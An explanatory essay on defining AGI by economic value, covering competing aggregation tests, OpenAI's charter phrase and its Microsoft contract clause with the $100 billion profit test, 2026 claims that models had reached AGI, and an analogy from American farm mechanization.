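# Defining AGI by economic value: adding up what AI produces and measuring it as the economy changes

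## What it means to define AGI by economic value

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do roughly the full range of mental work people can, rather than only one task such as playing chess or reading X-rays, but there is no agreed definition. The earliest definition in *AGI*, a short overview by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, dates from 1997. It combines the idea that AGI would rival the human brain in complexity and speed with the idea that it would be usable in nearly any industrial or military operation that otherwise needs human intelligence. Most later definitions emphasize one of these ideas. Cognitive definitions compare the machine with a human mind, while economic definitions consider which paid work AI can do, what that work is worth, or how much AI actually produces.

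### Cognitive and economic definitions

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI in cognitive terms, as AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It scores AI systems on ten equally weighted abilities, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing. The abilities come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model that psychologists built from over a century of ability tests. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%. GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%, with full marks in mathematics and zero for storing new long-term memories.

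The paper deliberately covers "human-level AI, not economy-level AI" and leaves economic measurement to other work, because narrow technology can also be very valuable. The iPhone, for example, generates billions of dollars, but nobody thinks it is generally intelligent. The paper uses a separate term, Replacement AI, for systems that do almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people.

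Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, makes the more general objection that economic value is not a cognitive property. A system can displace a worker by being cheaper and operating at larger scale, even if it doesn't match human cognition. It can also match human cognition in areas where no labor market exists. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), co-authored by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, adds that economically valuable tasks are only a subset of all tasks, so a definition restricted to them isn't general. Both objections seem correct, so an economic definition measures something other than general intelligence. This is a defect only if the goal is to measure general intelligence.

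Some people doubt that general intelligence can be measured at all. Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology at the University of Edinburgh, compares it to phlogiston and the aether, scientific concepts that turned out to refer to nothing real. One reply is to treat AGI as an economic term, as 4 gravitons does in *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term* (2025), a post on a physics blog. This avoids Vallor's objection because paid work certainly exists, whether or not general intelligence does.

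The more common motive is practical. The best defense Aguilera Briones can find for economic definitions is that AGI matters because of its effect on work, so a definition should track that effect. In *Do we already have AGI?*, the writer Benjamin Todd explains why human level is a natural place to draw the line. AI with a narrower range than a person remains a tool that makes people more productive, while AI that can do almost everything a person can is more like an increase in the number of workers, and could push growth far above its usual rate. A related term, transformative AI, refers only to the size of the effect, without comparing AI to humans. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *ETAI White Paper* (2024) credits the term to Holden Karnofsky, who used it to mean AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution.

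Forecasters also need an event that people could recognize if it happened. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organization RAND, defines AGI mainly by economically valuable work to emphasize measurable performance. Forecast dates depend heavily on the exact wording of the definition. The dates from a 2023 survey of AI researchers, which the report discusses, are now out of date but still illustrate this. The median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, and the median date for "full automation of labor" was 69 years later, in 2116.

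An economic definition of AGI suits companies because they sell work, but they also have a stake in whether AGI is judged to have been reached. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) compares their definitions: human performance at all tasks (Microsoft), at most cognitive tasks (Google), and at "most economically valuable work" (OpenAI's charter). Aguilera Briones points out that an economic definition can help the same firm tell regulators that AGI is not here yet and investors that it is nearly here.

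### Three tests that can disagree

"Most economically valuable work" sounds like one test. There are at least three in circulation, and people slide between them.

Under per-task superiority, an evaluator checks whether AI does each task better than a human and counts the tasks where it does. A task is a unit of work with a recognizable result, such as drafting a contract, and a job is a bundle of tasks. Under a value-share test, the evaluator adds up the value of the tasks AI can do and compares it with the value of all tasks. Under an aggregate-output test, the evaluator adds up the value of everything AI systems produce, whether or not they beat humans at any single task, and checks whether the total passes some threshold.

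Suppose an economy consists of ten tasks that are together worth $1 trillion a year. AI outperforms people at seven of them, which are worth $300 billion in total, and people are still better at the other three, which are worth $700 billion. AI then outperforms people at 70% of the work if we count tasks, but at 30% if we measure by value. Whether this is "most" work depends on which measure we use, and the phrase doesn't specify one.

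A second weakness of the count is that it depends on how someone divides work into tasks. If each of the three expensive tasks is split into four smaller ones, and people are still ahead on every piece, AI's record drops from seven out of ten to seven out of nineteen. The split changes nothing in the economy, and the dollar shares stay the same.

Benjamin Mann, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, prefers to weight by money. According to the summary *Economic Turing Test*, his "economic Turing test" uses a market basket of jobs and sets the threshold at 50%. The basket is similar to the basket of goods that statisticians use to compare the cost of living between countries.

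Aggregate output can give a different result from both of the other tests. Suppose people produce one million reports a year, worth $100 each, for a total of $100 million. AI reports are worse, and buyers value them at only $60 each, but AI produces ten million a year, for a total of $600 million. The AI total is six times the human total, even though AI loses every comparison between one of its reports and a human one.

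The value per report would fall as the supply grew elevenfold, but that example holds it constant. For a rough correction, we can treat the reports as all the labor in an economy and use the textbook model that the economist Tom Cunningham (2026) applies to AGI in *Taking AGI Literally*. In that model, output grows with labor to the power of two-thirds, as long as buildings and equipment stay fixed. Ten million AI units at 60% of human value amount to six million human units, so labor goes from one million to seven million. Output rises about 3.7-fold, and each unit of labor earns about 52% of what it did before. AI's total falls from $600 million to roughly $314 million, and the human total from $100 million to $52 million. AI's output can therefore legitimately be described as six times what people earn now or about three times what they earned before AI arrived.

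Cunningham's own argument for enormous growth depends only on the quantity of labor, so it doesn't require machines to be smarter than people. But he assumes that AI is a perfect substitute for human labor, which is a much stronger assumption than the reports example requires.

Attempts to count how many human workers AI output is equivalent to give very uncertain totals. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* that GPT-5 produced about 19 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day in 2025. Dividing that by the roughly 240,000 tokens a person gets through in a working day of thought gives 80 million digital workers. Dividing instead by the tokens GPT-5 needed for software tasks that take a human eight hours gives between 2.4 and 24 million. Epoch AI's combined estimate is 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million, and it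 applies only to tasks the model could already do. The top of that interval is 750 times the bottom, which is too wide a range to resolve many disputes about whether AI has reached a given threshold.

### Which dollar figure

All these examples put a dollar value on work, but there are several dollar values to choose from. The price of a loaf of bread is what the customer pays, say $5. Value added is the value of what a business sells minus the value of the inputs it buys, so if the bakery spent $2 on flour, yeast and electricity, its value added is $3. Gross domestic product (GDP) is the sum of value added across the economy, which keeps the flour from being counted twice. The wage bill is the total pay for a kind of work. If the bakery's staff earn $2 per loaf for baking and selling it, the wage bill is $2, and the owner keeps the remaining $1 of value added. Consumer surplus is how much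 more the loaf is worth to the buyer than its price. A customer who would have paid $8 gets a surplus of $3, which doesn't appear in anyone's accounts.

These figures are within a few dollars of each other for bread, but they can be very far apart for AI. Epoch AI compares an hour of debugging by a software engineer, at $50 to $100, with the same job done by GPT-5, at $1 to $10. The AI's work is worth $50 to $100 if measured by the wages it replaces, $1 to $10 if measured by AI revenue, and less than that if measured by value added, which subtracts what the seller spends on electricity. A customer who would otherwise have paid the engineer keeps the difference between the two prices, $40 to $99, as consumer surplus. The same repair is therefore worth 5 to 100 times as much on the wage measure as on the revenue measure.

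Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, expects such gaps to become normal. If machines can do most cognitive work, price, profit and GDP may diverge sharply from human benefit. Ruan proposes replacing them with measures of human flourishing. Current economic definitions of AGI still measure value in money, which has the advantage that people already record it.

### Capability, cost and use

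Saying that AI "can do" a piece of work is also ambiguous. It may mean that AI is able to do the task, that it can do it for no more than a person would cost, or that somebody is using it for the task. *AGI and the Limits of Value Production* (2026) makes the same distinction, noting that a task can be technically automatable well before automating it is attractive or any organization does it.

An AI might be able to check a building's wiring plan as well as an engineer, but use $200 of computing when the engineer charges $120. It has the capability, but no sensible firm would pay for it. If the computing cost falls to $20, the AI becomes cost-effective. Firms may still hold off because their insurer wants a licensed engineer's signature, or because nobody has reorganized the office. Until firms use the AI, it adds nothing to aggregate output. An AI that could cheaply outperform people at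 $900 billion of a $1 trillion economy, but that firms use for only $20 billion of it, would easily meet a definition based on capability or cost-effectiveness, but not one that requires more than $20 billion of output.

The length of the lag is an empirical question, and the precedents differ. Sarma and colleagues cite research showing that productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. They also note that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. They write that a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right, because they are forecasting different things.

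People often confuse what AI can do with its effect on the economy. In a comment thread on the blog Astral Codex Ten, one reader responded to a forecast that gave a 25% chance of AI "intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge work jobs" by 2027. The reader argued that employment in those fields should then be collapsing by the end of 2027, and offered to bet on it. But the forecast was about AI's intelligence, so it could come true without any fall in employment.

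It isn't obvious whether a definition should be based on capability or use. Capability gives earlier warning, and Sarma and colleagues recommend tying safety measures to it, since a dangerous ability can matter long before it spreads. Use is far easier to observe, and Aguilera Briones doubts that anyone can settle what is feasible across a whole economy without seeing it deployed. Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, willingly accepts that her own milestone depends on deployment. The milestone is an AI population that could maintain and copy itself if every human died. She expects AI companies and chipmakers to automate their own operations as soon as they can, and thinks anyone who disagrees has a real disagreement with her about the future, which a forecasting target should reveal.

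### What any total has to settle

Anyone who applies an economic definition of AGI has to decide whether to count tasks or add up their value, and which year's values to use. Julian Togelius (2024), in *On the "economic definition" of AGI*, objects that once machines do a kind of work, it becomes less valuable and people move on to something else. An evaluator can fix task values at their level before automation (base-year weights) or use prices and spending at the time of evaluation (current weights). ParrotRobot (2025), in *ParrotRobot's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, argues for current weights, with AGI defined as AI income exceeding half of GDP even after the economy has adjusted. Another user replied that values as measured today are more informative.

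Defining AGI by economic value also requires deciding how much of the output to credit to AI when people work alongside it. The investor Tomasz Tunguz cites OpenAI figures showing that in mid-August 2026 the company's research staff logged about 3.1 workdays of AI agents' time for every eight-hour human shift, so agents accounted for about three-quarters of the hours. Yet more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed a person to step in. The agents' share of the value depends on how those tasks would have turned out without that help, which logged hours don't measure.

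## OpenAI's charter definition and its contract with Microsoft

The best-known economic definition of AGI comes from the charter OpenAI published in April 2018. OpenAI says there that its mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It also makes a promise that depends on this definition. If a safety-conscious rival comes close to building AGI first, for example with a better-than-even chance of success within two years, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping. From 2019, OpenAI's contract with Microsoft also included a version of the definition, and a great deal of money depended on it.

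### The charter phrase, word by word

"Highly autonomous" could mean that a system can finish an assigned task without help, or that it can do a whole job without anyone assigning the tasks. Suppose an AI bookkeeper closes a firm's monthly accounts perfectly, but only when the manager tells it to, and leaves the manager to decide what to do about customers who haven't paid. It is highly autonomous if it only has to finish assigned tasks, but not if it has to do everything a human bookkeeper does in a month.

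"Outperform" could refer to the quality of the work or to value for money. If an AI translates a manual for $2 with a few more errors than a professional who charges $400, the professional's translation is better, but many customers would choose the AI. The definition also doesn't specify which humans the AI has to outperform. A chatbot may well draft a better will than the average adult, but people who pay for a will usually hire a lawyer.

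The word "most" has the problem described in the previous section, that counting tasks and adding up their value can give opposite answers. It also matters whether we count tasks or jobs. If every job consists of ten tasks and AI is better than people at eight of them, it outperforms people at 80% of tasks but at no complete job. In ordinary speech, "most" can also mean either 51% or nearly everything, and Aguilera Briones notes that forecasters often use a threshold above 90% of the economic roles that existed in 2025. An AI that could fill 60% of roles would pass a 51% threshold but fall far short of a 90% one.

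"Economically valuable work" might include only computer work, or physical work as well. Suppose a system outperforms people at all computer work but can't do physical work. If physical work makes up more than half of the total, the system meets the definition only when physical work is excluded. It is also unclear whether unpaid work counts. A parent may make the same dinner as a restaurant cook without being paid, and including the parent's cooking would increase physical work's share of the total.

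Each of the four expressions can be read in two ways, so the definition has sixteen possible readings. A system could meet the most lenient reading years before it met the strictest, and both readings would be consistent with the text.

Aguilera Briones grades the charter phrase and several rival definitions on how well each would let independent evaluators reach a public verdict on a system. The charter phrase gets "partial", the middle of three grades, on all five of his criteria. He considers it measurable in principle but expects the measurement to be enormous and contested. The phrase is meant to cover many fields, but whoever applies it still has to choose the list of occupations. It compares AI with human workers but leaves open the standards for quality, supervision, cost and time. The labor market changes slowly, but there is no fixed rule for how evaluators should reinterpret the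 list of occupations when it does change.

His reason for the remaining grade, a "partial" on autonomy, is harder to accept. He argues that readers have to infer the definition's position on autonomy from the idea of replacing a worker, but the definition begins with the words "highly autonomous". A better reason for the "partial" is that the charter doesn't say how much autonomy is enough.

These grades put the charter phrase in the middle of Aguilera Briones's table. Definitions that only require AI to beat humans at cognitive tasks do worse, with four lows, while the psychometric definition from Hendrycks and colleagues gets three highs. In a separate audit of who controls each definition, he records that OpenAI wrote the charter definition and can revise it internally through an undisclosed process. He did all the grading himself and acknowledges that nobody has tested whether other evaluators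 would agree.

### The contract from 2019 to 2026

A contract needs "something a little more concrete" (Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*) than the vague wording that is acceptable in a mission statement.

The partnership began in July 2019, when Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion, with an option for a second billion, according to GeekWire's review of documents from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. In return, Microsoft got exclusive cloud computing rights and a commercial license to OpenAI's technology. OpenAI announced at the time that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", so from the beginning, Microsoft's commercial rights were set to lapse if OpenAI reached AGI.

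The definition behind that limit became public only in 2026, when the contract appeared as an exhibit in Musk v. Altman, the trial over co-founder Elon Musk's claim that OpenAI had abandoned its charitable mission. *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* quotes the contract as defining AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". The charter's wording is almost the same, but it says "systems", which could mean a collection, with one AI writing code and another reading X-rays. Read literally, the contract requires a single system to outperform humans at most of the work, which is considerably harder. It isn't clear that anyone intended the difference.

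The trial did little to clarify the phrase. The Information, a technology news site, observed that AGI was ever-present in the courtroom but was not discussed directly. The judge reassured jurors that "this isn't a technical case" and barred both sides from going into detail about AGI's risks.

Under the early terms, OpenAI itself decided whether it had reached AGI. Holmes, Palazzolo and Efrati, in *OpenAI and Microsoft Duel Over AGI in High-Stakes Negotiation*, describe this as the one risk to Microsoft's access, which otherwise ran through 2030, because OpenAI's board could decide that its AI was able to outsmart humans and cut Microsoft off. The charter's definition was so loose that the board could easily have justified such a decision. OpenAI also had an interest in making it, since it would get its technology back.

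#### The $100 billion test

A 2023 agreement made that decision much harder to reach. The Information reported its terms in December 2024, citing documents that OpenAI had given to investors, and Willison quotes the key passage. OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had developed systems with "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" due to its earliest investors, including Microsoft, a total of about $100 billion according to the documents. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* says the profit test was added to charter-like wording about outperforming humans at most commercially valuable work, so OpenAI apparently had to meet both conditions.

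In 2019 OpenAI created a "capped-profit" arm, in which investors could earn returns up to a fixed limit. The $100 billion AGI threshold was the total that the early investors could earn before they reached their limits. It was not based on an estimate of the value of human work, or of how much of that work AI could do.

The caps were also very high. GeekWire quotes a July 2019 email in which Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, wrote that the cap was "larger than 90% of public companies" and so hardly constraining. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports on Microsoft planning documents from early 2023. The company had invested about $13 billion by then, so a $92 billion return would be about seven times its investment. If Microsoft's target was close to its maximum, Microsoft's own return made up most of the reported AGI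 threshold.

OpenAI was far from such sums when the two companies negotiated. According to GeekWire, notes by Mira Murati, then a vice president at OpenAI, recorded that the company's most-cited internal goal in 2022 was $100 million in revenue. The threshold for AGI was $100 billion in profit, a thousand times as much. At the end of 2024, The Decoder reported that OpenAI was still losing money and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029.

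#### From the expert panel to fixed payments

In October 2025 the companies signed a new agreement. OpenAI (2025) announced that it would still declare AGI, but that an independent expert panel would now have to verify the declaration. AGI would end Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property and its exclusive right to host the interface that other companies' software uses to call OpenAI's models. Once the panel verified AGI, OpenAI would also stop paying Microsoft a share of its revenue. Microsoft would have access to OpenAI's confidential research methods until verification or 2030, whichever came first. But its rights to the models and products would run through 2032 and would include any models built after AGI. A declaration could therefore no longer end all of Microsoft's access to OpenAI's technology, although OpenAI still stood to gain from making one.

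The panel was, on paper, an improvement on a board judging its own company. But The Decoder found no public criteria for the panel's decision, no information about who would sit on it, and no clear definition of AGI for it to apply. The heads of both companies had also been playing down the concept. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless then make it the linchpin* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calling AGI "not a super useful term" in August 2025, two months before he agreed to terms that relied on it.

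When OpenAI announced new funding and partners in February 2026, it and Microsoft issued a joint statement to reassure people that their deal still stood. They confirmed that the contractual definition of AGI, and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it, "remains the same" (OpenAI, 2026). The statement didn't include the definition, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the $100 billion test was still in force.

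Two months later the question mattered much less. Under the terms OpenAI (2026) announced on April 27, its revenue share payments to Microsoft continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Whether or not anyone builds AGI, Microsoft's license still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. Willison concluded that the AGI clause was dead, and the analysts at Directions on Microsoft (2026) read the terms the same way. Aguilera Briones is more careful, pointing out that the public documents don't explain why the companies made the change or whether the panel still has any function. The companies may well have found the clause unworkable, but neither has confirmed this.

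### Profit as a measure of AI output

The profit test replaces a vague phrase with a number, but profit is a company's sales minus its costs, and it can change enormously while the AI's work stays the same.

Suppose a company's AI systems do 10 billion hours of work a year that customers would otherwise pay people $50 an hour to do, or $500 billion in total. Computing costs the company $5 an hour, and with no serious rival it charges $20. Then a competitor launches an equally good system, and the two companies undercut each other until the price is $6. For simplicity, suppose the first company keeps all its customers and they buy the same number of hours.

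| | No rival, $20 an hour | Equal rival, $6 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue per year | $200 billion | $60 billion |
| Computing costs per year | $50 billion | $50 billion |
| Profit per year | $150 billion | $10 billion |
| Customers' savings per year | $300 billion | $440 billion |
| Time to reach $100 billion in total profit | 8 months | 10 years |

In both columns, the AI does the same work, and the company and its customers together gain $450 billion a year. Competition shifts most of the company's share to customers as consumer surplus, so the company takes ten years to reach the threshold instead of eight months. If several companies built AGI at about the same time, perhaps none of them would ever earn much from it.

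Costs have a similar effect. Cheaper chips would raise profit without making the AI any better at its work, while heavy spending on training the next model and the payments to Microsoft would lower profit. Thurrott's *Microsoft, OpenAI Tied AGI Metric to Profits, Not Intelligence* objected that Microsoft took 20% of OpenAI's revenue, which made the profit target harder to reach and favored Microsoft. In the example, a 20% revenue share costs the company $40 billion a year when it has no rival, and the company still passes the threshold within a year. With a rival, the share costs $12 billion a year, and the company loses $2 billion a year and never reaches the threshold.

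Thurrott assumed that the test required $100 billion in annual profits, and concluded that the partnership would last "basically forever". The passage that Willison quotes refers to total profits, which is a much easier test. A company that made $5 billion a year in profit from a chatbot with advertising would reach $100 billion after twenty years, even if the chatbot never improved. Profit also doesn't show how general a product is. The iPhone, which Hendrycks and colleagues use as their example of a valuable but narrow technology, would easily pass a $100 billion test. The reported agreement guards against this by keeping the requirement that AI outperform humans at most commercially valuable work, but it is still hard to judge whether an AI meets that requirement.

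There is still a reasonable case for using profit. Accountants can audit it, and a company can't create it by declaring that its software is AGI. Neowin's *Microsoft and OpenAI redefine the meaning of AGI* points out that if OpenAI listed its shares, anyone could check its progress every quarter. A profit test also protected Microsoft, which had invested billions and could otherwise have lost its rights through a vote of OpenAI's board. Profit also tends to understate value. Customers rarely keep paying for something worth less to them than its price, so a product that earns $100 billion has probably created at least that much value, and usually more.

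OpenAI wanted the clause so that it would get its technology back if it ever built AGI, and investors wanted their money before that happened. A test that can't be met until the systems can generate enough profit to pay the investors in full was a sensible compromise. Thurrott suggested that the companies could have tied the partnership to profits and left AGI out of it. That would have described the arrangement more accurately. The test makes sense as a commercial term, but I see no reason for anyone outside the contract to use it as a definition of AGI.

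However, the reported wording weakens the case for using profit as the measure, because it refers to the *ability to generate* profits. Auditors can verify what a company has earned, but what its systems could earn is a forecast. Suppose OpenAI had built a model and projected that it would make $25 billion a year for four years. Microsoft could have replied that rivals would push the price down or that customers would be slow to adopt it, and OpenAI's accounts could not have settled the dispute. But ability is closer to what most people mean by AGI. A company that gave away a brilliant system would earn nothing, but the system would still have the ability to make money. This is the same choice between capability and use discussed in the previous section.

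### Claims that AI already meets the definition

Around the start of 2026, the AI policy writer Dean Ball claimed that Claude Opus 4.5, a model from Anthropic, was basically AGI, or at least met OpenAI's definition of it. Ajeya Cotra disagreed with both claims in Planned Obsolescence, giving the example that Opus 4.5 couldn't run a vending machine at a profit. She didn't think better prompts or surrounding software would fix this, because AI agents still lagged behind people in learning on the job and in flexible long-term memory. She thought these weaknesses explained why agents did worse on long, open-ended projects even though they beat human experts at one-shot tasks.

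The vending machine is weak evidence that Opus 4.5 falls short of the charter definition, which requires only "most" work. Cotra treats that wording as similar to Wikipedia's "virtually all cognitive tasks", but Wikipedia's standard is much stricter, so a single failure counts more against meeting it. Her point about memory is stronger, because many jobs consist largely of long projects in which people learn as they go. Ball may have been thinking of assigned tasks that an AI finishes in one sitting, and Cotra of whole jobs. If so, they could agree about everything Opus 4.5 was able to do and still disagree about whether it was AGI.

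Cotra wrote that the term "AGI" is very easy to water down and that she tries to avoid it. She preferred to forecast her own milestone, the self-sustaining AI population from the previous section. She thought it might arrive within five years and was more likely than not to arrive within ten. She bet that many people who say we already have AGI would find that forecast absolutely crazy. If she is right, we can infer very little about what someone expects to happen next from their claim that we have reached AGI.

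OpenAI itself made the next claim on September 3, 2026, when it released GPT-6 Astra and its president, Greg Brockman, ended a briefing for reporters with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". Fried (2026) reports in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, relays a more direct version from the Washington Post: "I think we're there."

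It isn't clear which definition he was using. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era': OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, connects the claim to the charter phrase. Constantin instead gives OpenAI's definition as systems that are generally smarter than humans, which doesn't mention work. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman replied that the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes this exchange and concludes that AGI has become a marketing term and that Brockman might as well use it to his advantage.

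Under the October 2025 terms, a formal declaration of AGI would have gone to the expert panel, and OpenAI's payments to Microsoft depended on it. After April 2026 the payments no longer depended on a declaration, so Brockman could speak much more freely. The term seemed to matter even less to Altman. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reports that he had recently described AGI on a podcast as "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term".

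Astra was a large advance, especially at using a computer the way a person does. According to OpenAI figures reported by Franzen, Astra scored 72.6% on part of OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer tasks, and took roughly 40 minutes per task, while the company's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75. OpenAI also reported 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether an AI can work out unfamiliar problems. Franzen cautions that the software around a model can greatly affect that score. A month earlier, the chipmaker Nvidia had reported 100% on the test's public problems with its own system.

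Neither score measures whether an AI meets the charter's definition. A test of computer tasks can show that an AI is getting faster and more reliable, but it doesn't show how much of the economy's work resembles those tasks, or whether the AI does them better than the people who do them for a living. Mia Glaese, a researcher at OpenAI, also predicted at the briefing that users would delegate much more complex work, "with humans directing the work at a much higher level". An AI used that way fits the phrase "highly autonomous" better if the phrase means finishing assigned work than if it means running the whole job.

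Outside responses were mixed. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wrote that "AGI has arrived", though his company is a major partner of OpenAI. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs ARC-AGI-3, tested Astra and saw meaningful progress, but said it wasn't claiming the model was AGI. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age he was sure people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He is probably right, but such failures would count against Astra only under a cognitive definition of AGI. Very little of what an eight-year-old can do is economically valuable work, so an AI could fail at much of it and still meet the charter's definition.

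Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation and governance at the University of Sydney, criticized the charter phrase. She argued that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what societies choose to reward, and that the phrase favors economic productivity over things like care and ethical judgment. The same AI could therefore meet the definition in one country but not in another with different wages. She didn't accept that Astra was AGI, because she saw no definition or measurement stable enough to judge it by, which is also a reason not to be confident that it isn't AGI.

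The education writer Stefan Bauschard gave the response closest to the charter's own terms. In *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, Bauschard (2026) called Astra "Proto-AGI" and judged that the public evidence didn't yet show superiority at most economically valuable work. He took Brockman to be making the historical claim that people would later see this as the beginning of an era, much as the first smartphone began the smartphone era without every feature of today's phones. On that reading, Brockman could prove right even if Astra never met the charter definition.

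## Farm machinery and the changing value of automated work

The charter phrase "most economically valuable work" doesn't specify a year, and the history of farming shows how much the year matters. Machines such as tractors and combine harvesters took over most of the work that Americans did for a living in 1800. Farm work is now a tiny part of the US economy, so these machines don't perform most of the valuable work today. An AI that took over most of today's work could also end up doing only a small share of the valuable work in a later economy.

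### How much of the economy was farming

Weiss (1992), in *U. S. Labor Force Estimates and Economic Growth, 1800-1860*, estimates that about 74% of the American labor force worked on farms in 1800. The economist Stanley Lebergott had earlier estimated 83%. Weiss's figure is lower partly because he found that only about three-quarters of rural enslaved people worked in farming, while Lebergott had put the share at about nine in ten. By 2020, on-farm jobs made up 1.4% of US employment, according to US Department of Agriculture figures reported by AGDaily.

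Farming's share of output fell almost as far. *Accounting for Structural Change* (Dennis and İşcan, 2007) puts it at 40% in 1840 and slightly above 1% in 2000. USDA's *Ag and Food Sectors and the Economy* puts it at 0.8% of GDP in 2023. The share rises to 5.5% if we include food factories, shops, restaurants and other related industries, and American households spend 12.9% of their budgets on food, but both figures are still far below 40%.

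The number of farm jobs, unlike the share, has gone up. Weiss counts about 1.3 million farm workers in 1800, and the 1.4% share in 2020 amounts to 2.6 million full-time and part-time jobs. Each worker now produces much more. Gardner (2006), in *American Agriculture in the Twentieth Century*, writes that America produces seven times as much farm output as in 1900 with a third of the labor, or 21 times as much per worker. Each unit of output therefore takes about 95% less labor. Machinery explains only part of this gain, since milk yields per cow also rose greatly for reasons other than tractors.

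This story fits the United States better than England, where people often set it, because most American workers were still on farms when mechanization began. Broadberry, Campbell and van Leeuwen (2011), in *The Sectoral Distribution of the Labour Force and Labour Productivity in Britain*, estimate that farming employed 58% of England's workers in 1522 and 38% in 1700. For Britain in 1801, they put farming at 31% of both workers and output. Shaw-Taylor (2024), in *How important was agriculture before and during the Industrial Revolution?*, counts only men and gets higher figures for England and Wales, 64% in 1601 and 47% in 1701. On either estimate, farming employed less than half of the workers well before steam threshers or tractors existed, so those machines can't have taken over most of England's work.

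### The same machines at old and new values

Suppose people in a simple economy spend 100 units of money a year, 60 on farm products and 40 on everything else. Machines then take over all the farm work. The price of farm products falls by 95%, and people buy twice as much of them. Spending on farm products falls from 60 to 6, because 60 × 0.05 × 2 = 6. If total spending stays at 100, people now spend 94 on everything else.

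Machines do 60% of the economy's work at base-year weights and 6% at current weights. Both figures are correct measures of the same work by the same machines.

The gap comes almost entirely from prices. If the prices of other work haven't changed, spending 94 instead of 40 means that people buy 2.35 times as much of it. We can then value either year's purchases at either year's prices:

| | What people bought before | What people buy now |
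|---|---|---|
| At the old prices | 60 of 100 (60%) | 120 of 214 (56%) |
| At the new prices | 3 of 43 (7%) | 6 of 100 (6%) |

Moving across the table barely changes the machines' share, while moving down it cuts the share to about an eighth or a ninth of what it was. An evaluator with perfect records of everything machines produce could still get 56% or 6%, depending on which price list they applied.

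In the farming example, machines have taken over 60% of the old work, and machine work makes up 6% of what people now pay for. The average of the two, 33%, measures neither of these things. A technology that does a third of the work at both sets of weights would have the same average but a very different effect on the economy. Statisticians do combine old and new prices when they calculate GDP growth, but they are measuring one thing, the growth of output between two dates, and neither year's prices are more correct for that purpose.

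### Why the share falls

In the 1960s, the economist William Baumol described one reason for the fall, now called Baumol's cost disease. In a simple example, farmhands and barbers earn similar wages, and machines then make each farmhand twenty times as productive while barbers still cut two heads of hair an hour. As the economy gets richer and wages rise elsewhere, barbershops have to raise pay too or lose their barbers to other jobs. Haircuts therefore become more expensive compared with bread. Because cheap bread can't replace a haircut, people keep paying for haircuts, and a growing share of their spending goes to work that machines haven't improved.

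How far spending shifts depends on how easily people can replace one kind of work with another. Economists often describe this with a formula for the share of spending that goes to each task:

s_i = a_i p_i^(1−σ) / Σ a_j p_j^(1−σ)

Here s_i is task i's share of spending, and p_i is its price. The weight a_i is this share when all prices equal 1, and the sum in the denominator runs over all tasks. The elasticity of substitution is σ, so if one task becomes 1% cheaper relative to another, people buy about σ% more of it relative to the other.

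Spending is price times quantity, so how a price cut changes a task's share of spending depends on σ. When σ is below 1, the tasks are poor substitutes, so a 1% price cut raises the task's relative quantity by less than 1% and its share falls. When σ is exactly 1, the share stays the same, and when σ is above 1, it rises. In the farming example, a is 0.6 and the price falls from 1 to 0.05. Farming's share drops from 60% to 25% if σ is 0.5, stays at 60% if σ is 1, and rises to 97% if σ is 2.

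However, the formula can't produce the 6% in the example. Even if σ is zero, so that people buy the two kinds of product in fixed proportions whatever the prices, the share falls only to 7%. People bought twice as much food but 2.35 times as much of everything else, even though food had become far cheaper. They must have had another reason for shifting their spending away from food.

That reason is Engel's law, the finding that people spend a smaller share of their income on food as they get richer. A family whose income doubles doesn't eat twice as much. Dennis and İşcan model this by assuming that everyone needs a fixed minimum of food before choosing between food and other things. As incomes grow, that minimum takes up less of the budget.

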